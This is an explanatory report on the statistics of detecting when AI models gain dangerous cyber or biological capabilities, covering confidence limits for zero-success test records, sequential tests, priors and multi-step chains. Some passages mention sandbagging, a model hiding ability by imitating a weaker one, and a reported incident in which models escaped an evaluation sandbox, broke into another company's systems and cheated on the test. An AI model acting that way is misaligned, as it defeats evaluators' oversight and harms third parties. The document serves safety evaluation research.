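# Detecting the onset of a dangerous capability when earlier models almost never succeed

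## What is the onset of a dangerous capability, and why is it hard to see?

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into a simulated company network, while the later GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed. A dangerous capability is an ability that people, or a model acting on its own, could use to cause severe harm. Its onset is the point at which a model's success rate on a dangerous task passes a stated level. Developers and governments want to find that point before a model reaches the public, but until shortly before the onset, most of their evidence is failures, and a failure can have several causes.

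### How a test stands in for a threat

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model could add to the risk of severe harm. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, such tests typically concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research that runs without people. Evaluators cannot test a model by letting it attack a real hospital, so they start from a threat scenario. The Forum advises companies to specify the attacker, the vulnerability and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the amount of damage. Evaluators then build a task that resembles the scenario, or the part of it they think matters most.

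That part may be a single skill. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory technique is what keeps novices from making a biological weapon, evaluators can test whether a model can guide novices through laboratory procedures. Other tests simulate a long stretch of the attack. In cybersecurity, evaluators do this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, an intrusion into a company network takes 32 steps.

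A test never fully matches the real task it stands in for. AISI describes the network in The Last Ones as small and weakly defended, so a model that takes it over might still fail against a well-run bank. The danger also depends on who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor, and cites two biology studies with different results. In one study, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Evaluators would therefore have reported a worrying ability if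 they had tested protocol writing, but not if they had tested laboratory work.

Whatever the task, developers use the test result to make decisions about safeguards or release. Several large developers have published safety policies that name a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, such as closer monitoring or limiting access to selected users. Nobody can observe ability directly, so a policy also needs a trigger, the test result that prompts action. The trigger is usually set somewhat below the capability threshold to leave a margin for error. Developers can also act before they have proof that a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the highest level on its cyber scale for its upcoming Astra model, and in September it said it would limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

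### Whether a model can, and how often it does

The unit of evidence is the trial, which is one complete attempt by a model at a task, from the start until it succeeds, fails or runs out of budget. The success rate is the probability that one trial succeeds. Evaluators can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from the share of their trials that succeeded.

For a task with many steps, evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. End-to-end success means that the model completes every step in one trial, without help. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step network attack. The best single run completed 22 steps, but by the end-to-end standard it counts as a failure, the same as a run that completed none.

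A success rate depends on the model's setup as well as on the model itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the form of access, the configuration settings, the tools and the computing budget among a test's background conditions, and changing any of these can change the score. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, better tools, retries, further training or a larger token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one trial). The definition of onset should therefore require the success rate to pass the stated level under strong elicitation, because a determined attacker will not stop at the default settings.

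Someone also has to choose the level, and people often confuse whether the model can do the task at all with how often it succeeds. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, the model completed the whole chain in 2 of 10 attempts. This result shows that the model can complete the chain, but leaves its success rate quite uncertain.

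The two measures can even rank models differently. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models for attack skills, found that Sol solved all 22 of a set of short challenges at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra solved only 20 of them at least once, yet Irregular judged Astra the stronger model on that set and on its two others. On one of those two, a set of 11 long scenarios, Sol had solved 7 at least once, but its average success rate was 27%. Solving a challenge "at least once" is a generous standard, and each extra trial makes it easier to meet.

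Researchers tend to define capability in terms of reliability. For example, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, counts a capability as present only if average performance stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that are practically impossible for a model from tasks that it solves reliably, and treats stray successes in between as lucky guesses. This approach is sensible for most purposes, but it leaves out something important about dangerous tasks, because an attacker who can run a campaign (many attempts at the same goal) may need only one lucky guess. The success rate matters more to an attacker when each attempt is expensive or when a failed one alerts the defenders.

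Much of the difficulty of seeing an onset comes from this gap between "ever" and "often". Suppose that the success rate is zero in one model, one in a hundred in the next and one in two in the model after that. The first step turns a model that cannot do the task into one that can, but a test of ten trials will probably miss it. The same test would almost certainly catch the second step. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes how models long stayed at a "near zero success rate" on a set of Irregular's difficult private challenges, and then improved significantly over a short period. That improvement was easy to notice, but any earlier changes while the rate was still "near zero" were not.

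### Four explanations of a zero score

A test record with no successes has four possible explanations, and more than one may be true at once.

The model may be unable to do the task because it lacks some knowledge or skill that it would need more training to acquire. Most people assume this, and they are often right. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls such an ability absent, and uses "latent" for an ability that the right prompt or a direct intervention in the model's workings can bring out.

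An evaluation may miss a rare success because it has too few trials. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts will usually fail ten times in a row. Long tasks take time and money, so ten or twelve trials per model is normal for a range like AISI's hardest. GPT-6 Astra's median solve of that range took 42.6 hours and $429 of model usage, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

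Weak elicitation can also produce a score at or near zero. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a well-known case. On a benchmark of software flaws called buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies its tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Refusals cause a related problem, since a model that declines to attack anything scores the same as a model that does not know how. AISI therefore switched off the cyber safeguards of the models it tested on its hardest range. A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

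Finally, a model may fail because the test is faulty. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as evidence of a missing ability, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or a program that misreads the model's answer. Some tasks have no solution. CSIS reports that OpenAI had models in training work on "accidentally impossible tasks" in the weeks before a security incident in July 2026. Equipment can also fail. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on the AISI range. AISI excluded that run from the count. Scoring it as a failure would have wrongly attributed the equipment problem to the model.

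Each explanation calls for a different check. Running more trials helps with bad luck but not with poor tools, and better tools don't help if the task is impossible. The clearest way to show that a task is possible is for somebody to solve it, and a later model's success can show this in retrospect. Astra got into the network that Sol had failed to enter, so Sol's zero cannot be due to a network without a way in. Astra's success does not show whether Sol would have succeeded in a hundred trials or with better scaffolding. Before any model has succeeded, evaluators lack even this much evidence. In the spring of 2026, no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, and evaluators could not tell from the scores alone whether the task was hard or broken.

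### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When a model completes a task, it shows that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound on its ability. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because more training, new scaffolding or a way of using the model that nobody has thought of yet might turn it into a success. Barnett and Thiergart write that there are "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited".

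To conclude from a model's failure on a task that it lacks a dangerous capability, evaluators have to add assumptions. For misuse by people, the main assumption is that evaluators are better than any attacker at getting the model to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could hold in principle, since evaluators may have versions of the model without safety training and may be able to train it further on the dangerous task. But the advantage lasts only as long as attackers cannot steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that companies could stop a determined state from stealing them. Evaluators must also assume that the task is a good proxy for the real threat and that the model was trying to succeed.

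Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalises the assumption that the model is trying. He describes the evaluator and the model by the inputs that each can tell apart. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can always answer as if it drew fewer, whereas thorough testing will expose a model that draws coarser ones, because it cannot fake the distinctions it misses. Behavioural tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a model can distinguish, but they can set an upper bound only if one assumes that the model cooperates. Mahran shows that no amount of further elicitation helps against a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. This result establishes what could happen and is not evidence that any particular model has hidden anything. For most recorded scores of zero, ordinary under-elicitation seems the more likely problem.

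Developers still rely on failures as evidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can establish that the risk before safeguards is low enough by showing that a model leaves the key bottlenecks in place, which in practice means showing that it fails at something. Barnett and Thiergart would rightly reply that this conclusion is only as good as the elicitation behind it. Repeated failures do limit how high the success rate can be in the evaluators' setup, but they don't limit what a different user could get from the same model with a different setup, which is usually the information a policy requires.

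Lower bounds also rest on an assumption, though a milder one, that the success is genuine. In the July 2026 incident, according to CSIS, OpenAI's models escaped from a cyber evaluation's isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Passing a test with stolen information is not evidence of the skill it measures, although the break-in itself was evidence of considerable capability.

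### Late and spurious alarms

A trigger can fail by firing late, after a model has already passed the capability threshold, or by firing spuriously, when the capability is absent.

Any of the three misleading explanations of a zero can make an alarm late, and so can the evaluation schedule. Barnett and Thiergart note that a dangerous ability may appear between scheduled evaluations, or without the weaker precursor abilities that evaluators were watching for. Until the alarm, people use the model without the safeguards that the policy would have required. The developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Defenders also lose time before models with downloadable weights catch up. Those models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to an AISI analysis covered in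 The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. An alarm that comes three months late uses up much of that lead. Even an alarm before release can come too late, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

A false alarm mainly harms legitimate users, because the skills that help an attacker also help the people who look for flaws in order to fix them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells firms to weigh these benefits to defenders when they manage cyber risks. Safeguards can withhold much of this help. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work in tests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber,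 a less restricted model for defenders, responded to 95%. Withholding that help from security staff may be justified if the danger is real, but it makes nobody safer if the alarm was false.

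## How much can a series of failures rule out?

A model with a high success rate is unlikely to fail every trial. If a model does fail every trial, evaluators can calculate the success rate above which that result would be implausible, and they can reasonably rule out any higher rate.

### The highest rate that a clean sheet leaves open

Let p be a model's success rate on a task, and suppose that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. The probability that n trials all fail is then (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds half the time would fail ten trials in a row only about 0.1% of the time, while a model with a 5% success rate would do so about 60% of the time. Ten failures in a row are therefore a good reason to reject a success rate of 50%, but not a rate of 5%.

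To get a limit, evaluators choose how improbable a record must be before they reject the rate behind it. The usual choice is 5%. The highest rate that survives is then the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for a test record with no successes. Whatever the true rate is, evaluators who use this method will set their limit below it at most 5% of the time. The 95% describes the method, so it does not mean that this particular model's rate has a 95% chance of lying below the limit.

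The limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reading about operations with no recorded complications, but only for samples of more than 30. With ten trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. In a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which stays within about 1% of the exact limit even for very small samples.

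The table gives the limits for several sample sizes. Its last two columns show the total cost and hours for the trials if each costs $168 and takes 15.4 hours. Constantin reports these figures as the medians for GPT-6.2 Astra's solves of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still open | Shortcut, 3/n | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | $840 | 77 hours |
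| 10 | 26% | 30% | $1,680 | 154 hours |
| 12 | 22% | 25% | $2,016 | 185 hours |
| 15 | 18% | 20% | $2,520 | 231 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | $5,040 | 462 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | $50,232 | 4,605 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | $503,160 | 46,123 hours |

Real tests fall in the upper rows. On The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 times each with up to 100 million. None completed the attack. Fifteen failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 18%, and five with a rate of up to 45%, so the evidence is weaker at the larger budget, where a model is more likely to succeed.

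### What more trials would cost

By this estimate, ruling out a 1% success rate on a range like Zero Energy would cost about $50,000. The true cost could be higher, because the $168 figure comes from successful runs, and a failing model may keep working until its budget runs out. A company that trains frontier models can still afford this, so money alone does not explain why evaluators stop at ten or twelve trials.

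Time is the tighter constraint. One copy of the range would need 192 days to run 299 trials back to back. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. It would have needed about 48 copies running around the clock to fit 299 trials into those four days. Ruling out a 0.1% success rate takes ten times as many trials, which would take more than five years on a single copy.

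Measuring a low success rate takes even more trials. If evaluators estimate the rate p from the share of successes in n trials, the estimate's typical relative error is √((1 − p)/(np)). For a rate of 50%, 12 trials bring this error below 30%. The same precision takes 1,100 trials for a rate of 1% and about 11,100 for 0.1%. When p is small, the relative error is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of successes, so evaluators need about 11 successes for a 30% error. They therefore can't tell from ten or twelve trials whether a low success rate is rising from one model to the next.

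### From one trial to a campaign

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in B attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^B. When p is 1%, this probability is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred.

After n failures and no successes, evaluators still can't exclude a 95% chance that an attacker with n attempts succeeds at least once. For example, ten failures leave open every success rate up to the one at which ten failures in a row have a probability of 5%. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit on the attacker's chance of success to 10%, evaluators need about 28 times as many failed trials as the attacker has attempts. To lower it to 1%, they need about 298 times as many.

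*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a clean sheet, which is evidence about single attempts, and a campaign, which creates the risk. It also shows how much a campaign's chance of success depends on whether its attempts are independent. In one example, a hidden factor takes effect with probability r and makes every attempt in a campaign succeed; otherwise, every attempt fails. If each attempt is a complete trial, the campaign's chance of success is r, however many attempts it includes. With r at 1%, a campaign of a hundred attempts has a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent.

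But the same hidden factor also weakens the test. Suppose a model can break into a network only if its prompt happens to steer it towards the right tool, and evaluators use one prompt throughout. Their ten failures then count as only one observation about prompts, and one failure can't rule out an average success rate as high as 95%. An attacker who writes a new prompt for each attempt gets a new chance each time to find one that works. The formula is therefore most misleading when evaluators repeat one setup and attackers vary theirs. It also fails if the attacker learns from failures, because p then rises during the campaign.

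### Testing for absence

A confidence limit gives the highest success rate that is still consistent with the results, but a policy usually requires a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model's rate is below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this decision as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators start by assuming that the rate is at or above a threshold, which places the burden of proof on the claim of safety. They conclude that the capability is absent only if so few trials succeed that this assumption becomes implausible.

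With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model, the smallest test has 299 trials and allows no successes. A test's power is the probability that it clears a model whose success rate is below the threshold. A model that never succeeds always passes the 299-trial test, but a model with a rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. Evaluators can raise the power by allowing one success, but they then need 473 trials to keep the risk at 5%. The model with a rate of 0.1% passes this longer test 92% of the time.

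Ten failed trials can't show that a model's success rate is below 1%, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail all ten 90% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported negative findings with too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Those findings may still be true, but the trials could not have established them.

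Evaluators can run fewer trials by checking the evidence after each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two candidate success rates, such as 1% and 0.1%. After each trial, the evaluators calculate how many times more probable the results so far are under a 0.1% rate than under a 1% rate. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If the ratio reaches 20, they stop and declare the capability absent. A model with a 1% rate has at most a 5% chance of being cleared this way. If the ratio falls to one tenth, they stop without clearing the model, which happens at most 10% of the time when the rate is 0.1%.

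In this example, the test ends after 332 trials if all of them fail, whereas a fixed-size test needs 473 to give the same guarantees. One success adds about 255 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction in trials at up to 40% when the capability is absent. The reduction is even larger when the model is capable, since a model that succeeds half the time will usually end the test within a handful of trials.

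Developers test for many capabilities at once, which further increases the number of failures they need. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities and evaluators test each with a 5% risk of error, they have up to a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out, divides the permitted risk among the tests. With ten capabilities, each test is allowed only a 0.5% risk of error, so ruling out a success rate of 1% or more takes 528 consecutive failures instead of 299.

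### What evaluators believed beforehand

The calculations so far leave out what evaluators knew before the test, which Bayesian statistics takes into account. Evaluators start from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible they find each success rate, and update it with the results. They can then state the probability that this model's rate lies below some value, which a confidence limit can't give them.

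How far a series of failures should shift belief from one success rate to another depends on how much more probable the failures are under one rate than the other. Ten failures are over 900 times more probable at a rate of 1% than at 50%, so they should nearly eliminate 50% in favour of 1%. But they are only 1.05 times more probable at 0.5% than at 1%, so they barely help distinguish those two rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests that send harmful requests to a model. Evaluators need 138 trials with no successes to double the odds in favour of 0.5% over 1%, and 458 to raise them tenfold. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1% instead, 520 requests with no successes shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, concludes that test records with no successes are good evidence about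 common harms but poor evidence about rare ones.

When the record contains no successes, the prior strongly affects the limit on the success rate p. If the prior density is proportional to (1 − p)^(b − 1), then after n failures the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + b)), which is the ordinary formula with b extra failures. Setting b to 1 makes all rates equally plausible before testing and adds one imaginary failure. Setting b to 289 lowers the limit to 1% after ten real failures, but the evaluators would have assumed 289 of the 299 failures used to calculate it.

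Other priors produce even larger differences. The table compares four after the same clean sheets.

| Belief before the test | 95% limit after 10 failures | 95% limit after 299 failures |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally plausible | 24% | 1% |
| Jeffreys prior, a common default with extra weight near 0% and 100% | 17% | 0.6% |
| Even odds that the rate is exactly zero, otherwise all rates equally plausible | 5% | 0% |
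| Rate probably near 50%, held as firmly as if 5 of 10 earlier trials had succeeded | 42% | 3% |

An evaluator might start with a 50% probability that the model cannot do the task at all, and spread the other 50% evenly over all possible success rates. After 18 failures in a row, this evaluator would be 95% sure that the model cannot do the task. That seems too soon, since a model that succeeds once in fifty trials would fail 18 times in a row about 70% of the time. It happens because the evaluator gave very little probability to success rates as low as one in fifty.

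*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice, and recommends that analysts put what they know into the prior. It also warns against using a cautious upper limit in later calculations. For example, if evaluators insert the 26% limit into the formula for the campaign of ten attempts, they get a 95% chance of success. If they instead start with all rates equally plausible and average over them, weighting each by its plausibility after ten failures, they get 48%. The 95% is a legitimate worst case, but it would be a poor basis for estimating the expected harm.

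Near the onset of a capability, the record of earlier models is a bad guide to a new one, though it is the obvious source for a prior. A prior built on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in AISI's tests on Zero Energy would have made GPT-6 Astra's success there look unlikely. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the limit under several priors, including one that gives real weight to a jump in capability. If the decision is the same under all of them, the choice of prior does not matter, but after ten failures the decision will often depend on it.

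### Many runs of one task, or many tasks

Even 299 failures on Zero Energy would be evidence only about Zero Energy. A policy covers a whole class of targets, and a model may break into other networks easily even if some peculiarity of this one makes it fail every time.

A test of GPT-6 Astra on ordinary computer tasks shows how strong this effect can be. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran the model five times on each of 50 tasks. It solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks in four of the five runs, and six tasks never. The overall success rate was 87%. If that rate applied to every task, the model would fail all five runs on about one task in 29,000, but it did so on 6 of the 50. Someone who had tested only one of those six tasks would have badly underestimated the model, and more runs of the same task would have made them more confident in that estimate.

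Repeated runs are more informative when the model's results vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1, chosen as a mid-range model, five times on 32 coding test points. The model passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. A model close to the onset of a capability probably behaves more like GLM-5.1 did on those 16 points, so evaluators who expect an onset have reason to run repeats as well as new tasks.

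*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates these two sources of variation. Scores vary between tasks because some tasks are harder than others, and within a task because the agent is inconsistent. If evaluators run K tasks T times each, the variance of the average score is the between-task variance divided by K, plus the within-task variance divided by K × T. Adding tasks therefore reduces both parts, while adding runs of the same tasks reduces only the within-task part.

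The same logic applies when every trial fails. Suppose that a model can reliably break into 10% of company networks and never into the rest. If evaluators pick one network at random and attack it 300 times, they have a 90% chance of seeing no successes. If they spread the 300 trials over 30 networks, ten each, that chance falls to 4%. The formula for the upper limit still works if n is the number of networks. With no successes on thirty networks, the model could still be able to break into up to 9.5% of such networks. According to Constantin, AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, so building thirty such ranges one after another would take more than twelve years. The supply of good tasks therefore limits testing more than the price of trials does.

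Hierarchical models are the standard way to analyse results from many tasks. They give each task its own success rate and assume that these rates come from a common distribution, so the results on one task affect the estimates for the others. AISI's *HiBayES* is a software package for this kind of analysis, intended for small samples. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, many tasks were either always or never solved, and a statistical model that let the success rate vary between tasks fitted the data better than one that did not. But if an AI model has failed every task, there are no successes to inform the estimates and no way to tell from the results how much the tasks differ, so the answer again depends heavily on the prior.

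A similar problem affects the intraclass correlation, a popular measure of how far a score can be trusted. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the variance in single-run scores that reflects real differences between agent configurations. If it is 0.5, averaging four runs raises reliability to 0.8, a common target. If it is 0.2, sixteen runs are needed. On one task, the configurations barely differed in score, which made the required number of runs far larger. When every configuration scores zero, the scores have no variance and the measure is undefined. Identical zeros give no information about which model is closest to success, even though they look perfectly consistent.

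Results also vary with the scaffold, and neither more runs nor more tasks can remove that variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had a reliability of at least 0.94 on every benchmark. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models did better with one scaffold and some with another. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The paper studied rankings rather than scores of zero, but a series of failures likewise sets an upper limit on a model's success rate only with the scaffold that was used.

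### Where testing runs out

Engineers faced the same statistical problem decades earlier, when they had to show that critical software would almost never fail. For them, the rare event was a software failure, and the evidence was a long period of correct operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, were responding to a requirement that the probability of failure be below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In the original article, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they argued that the dependability people demand of critical software is often near or beyond what anyone can achieve, and more often beyond what anyone can demonstrate.

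Whether AI evaluators face the same barrier depends on how many attempts they need to guard against. For an attack that a criminal group could try only a few times before the defenders noticed, several hundred trials on each of a few dozen ranges would be expensive but possible. For a cheap attack that many people might try ten thousand times in total, evaluators would need about 284,000 failed trials to limit the chance of even one success to 10%, which would cost about $48 million on a range like Zero Energy. Kaur calculates that if the dangerous success rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the safe alternative is half that rate, even 100,000 failed trials can't double the odds in favour of safety. The software engineers also had the advantage of testing the same program that would later run, whereas attackers can change a model's tools and prompts after the test.

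More informative trials can get around part of this barrier. Kaur gives an illustrative example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. When the choice is between success rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same shift takes about 4,400 failures in a row. Real evaluators would have to measure the procedure's success rates on models whose abilities they already know. Before any model has succeeded at a task, they have no dangerous model on which to measure the 90% rate.

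## Why can success on a whole chain stay near zero while every step improves?

A model can improve a great deal while its test record stays clean, because finishing a long task takes many smaller successes in a row. Suppose that a task has k steps, that the model must pass all of them, and that the first failure ends the trial. If q₁ is the probability of passing the first step, q₂ the probability of passing the second after passing the first, and so on, then the end-to-end success rate is:

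p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

If every step has the same success rate q, this product rule becomes p = q^k.

### A chain of 32 steps

The table applies the rule to four imaginary models on a chain of 32 equally hard steps, the same number as in The Last Ones. In the third column, a completed chain counts as 32 steps.

| Success on each step | End-to-end success | Mean steps passed before the first failure | Chance that ten trials all fail |
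|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 0.06% |

Between the first two rows, the end-to-end success rate grows 43-fold, but an evaluator running ten trials would probably see both models fail every time. The rate less than triples between the last two rows, but everybody would notice that change. End-to-end success rises from 1% to 50% as step success rises from 86.6% to 97.9%.

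End-to-end success measures whether a model completes the whole chain, which is what matters in a threat scenario, but it doesn't show how far the failed runs got. Step success shows progress early but makes the last gains look trivial, because a model that finishes one time in five and one that finishes half the time differ by only three percentage points in step success. The mean number of steps passed rises throughout, but it doesn't show where the danger begins. For example, the model in the third row gets through less than half of the chain on average and still completes it in 19% of trials.

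The same progress looks smooth on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of q^k is k × log q, and when q is close to 1, log q is roughly proportional to the negative of the step failure rate. A steady fall in step failures therefore appears as a nearly straight line on a log chart and a sudden upturn on an ordinary one. But evaluators can only plot that line if they observe some successes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. At 80% per step, they would need about 1,260 trials to expect one success.

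When a step's success rate is close to 100%, it helps to take the logarithm of the failure rate instead. A 2026 note by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, calls this counting the "nines" of reliability: 90% is one nine, 99% is two. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows why nines matter for long chains. If each step succeeds with probability q, success on the whole chain falls to s after ln(s)/ln(q) steps. For s = 50%, that is about 7 steps when q is 90%, 69 when it is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. Someone who follows only short tests may therefore think progress is slowing when the length of chain a model can finish is growing fastest.

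### The debate on abrupt abilities

Similar arithmetic lies behind a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) recounts an early case, in which the first GPT model's performance at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative jumped at some point in its training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and then rise well above it.

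Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the answer to a sum takes five tokens and counts as correct only when all five are right, the score is roughly the success rate per token raised to the fifth power. This is the product rule again, with tokens in place of steps. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides on the paper, likewise identifies the underlying quantity as the probability of getting each token right. Metrics that change smoothly with this probability show no jump.

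Wei wrote in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that such critiques did not convincingly debunk emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the question more directly, using two sets of exam questions and versions of models saved during training. Besides marking answers right or wrong, it measured the probability each model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three metrics began to improve only once the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a certain point. Each multiple-choice question has only one answer to score, so multiplying success rates across steps can't explain this result.

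All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump, but some jumps remain under finer scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a binary metric but grows smoothly on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the answer depends partly on what the metric indicates about mastery of the task.

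The label matters little for safety because the harm may itself be all-or-nothing. A criminal who wants to encrypt a company's files gains nothing from a model that fails one step before reaching them. If later models reach the files half the time, the danger has jumped, even if each step improved gradually. Schaeffer's argument suggests that evaluators might get a warning by tracking a quantity that improves smoothly before the jump, but it is no reason to discount the jump itself.

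Other harms can occur even when a model completes only part of the chain. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), a test of hacking skills, gives partial credit for stages such as recovering credentials or gaining a first foothold. Stolen credentials are useful to a criminal even if the model gets no further, and a skilled person could take over where the model stopped.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

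Few real tasks divide neatly into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of the results. For each minute that a task would take a human, an agent runs the same risk of failing, no matter how far it has already got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is:

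p = 2^(−t/T)

This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. It also predicts that, relative to the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth as long.

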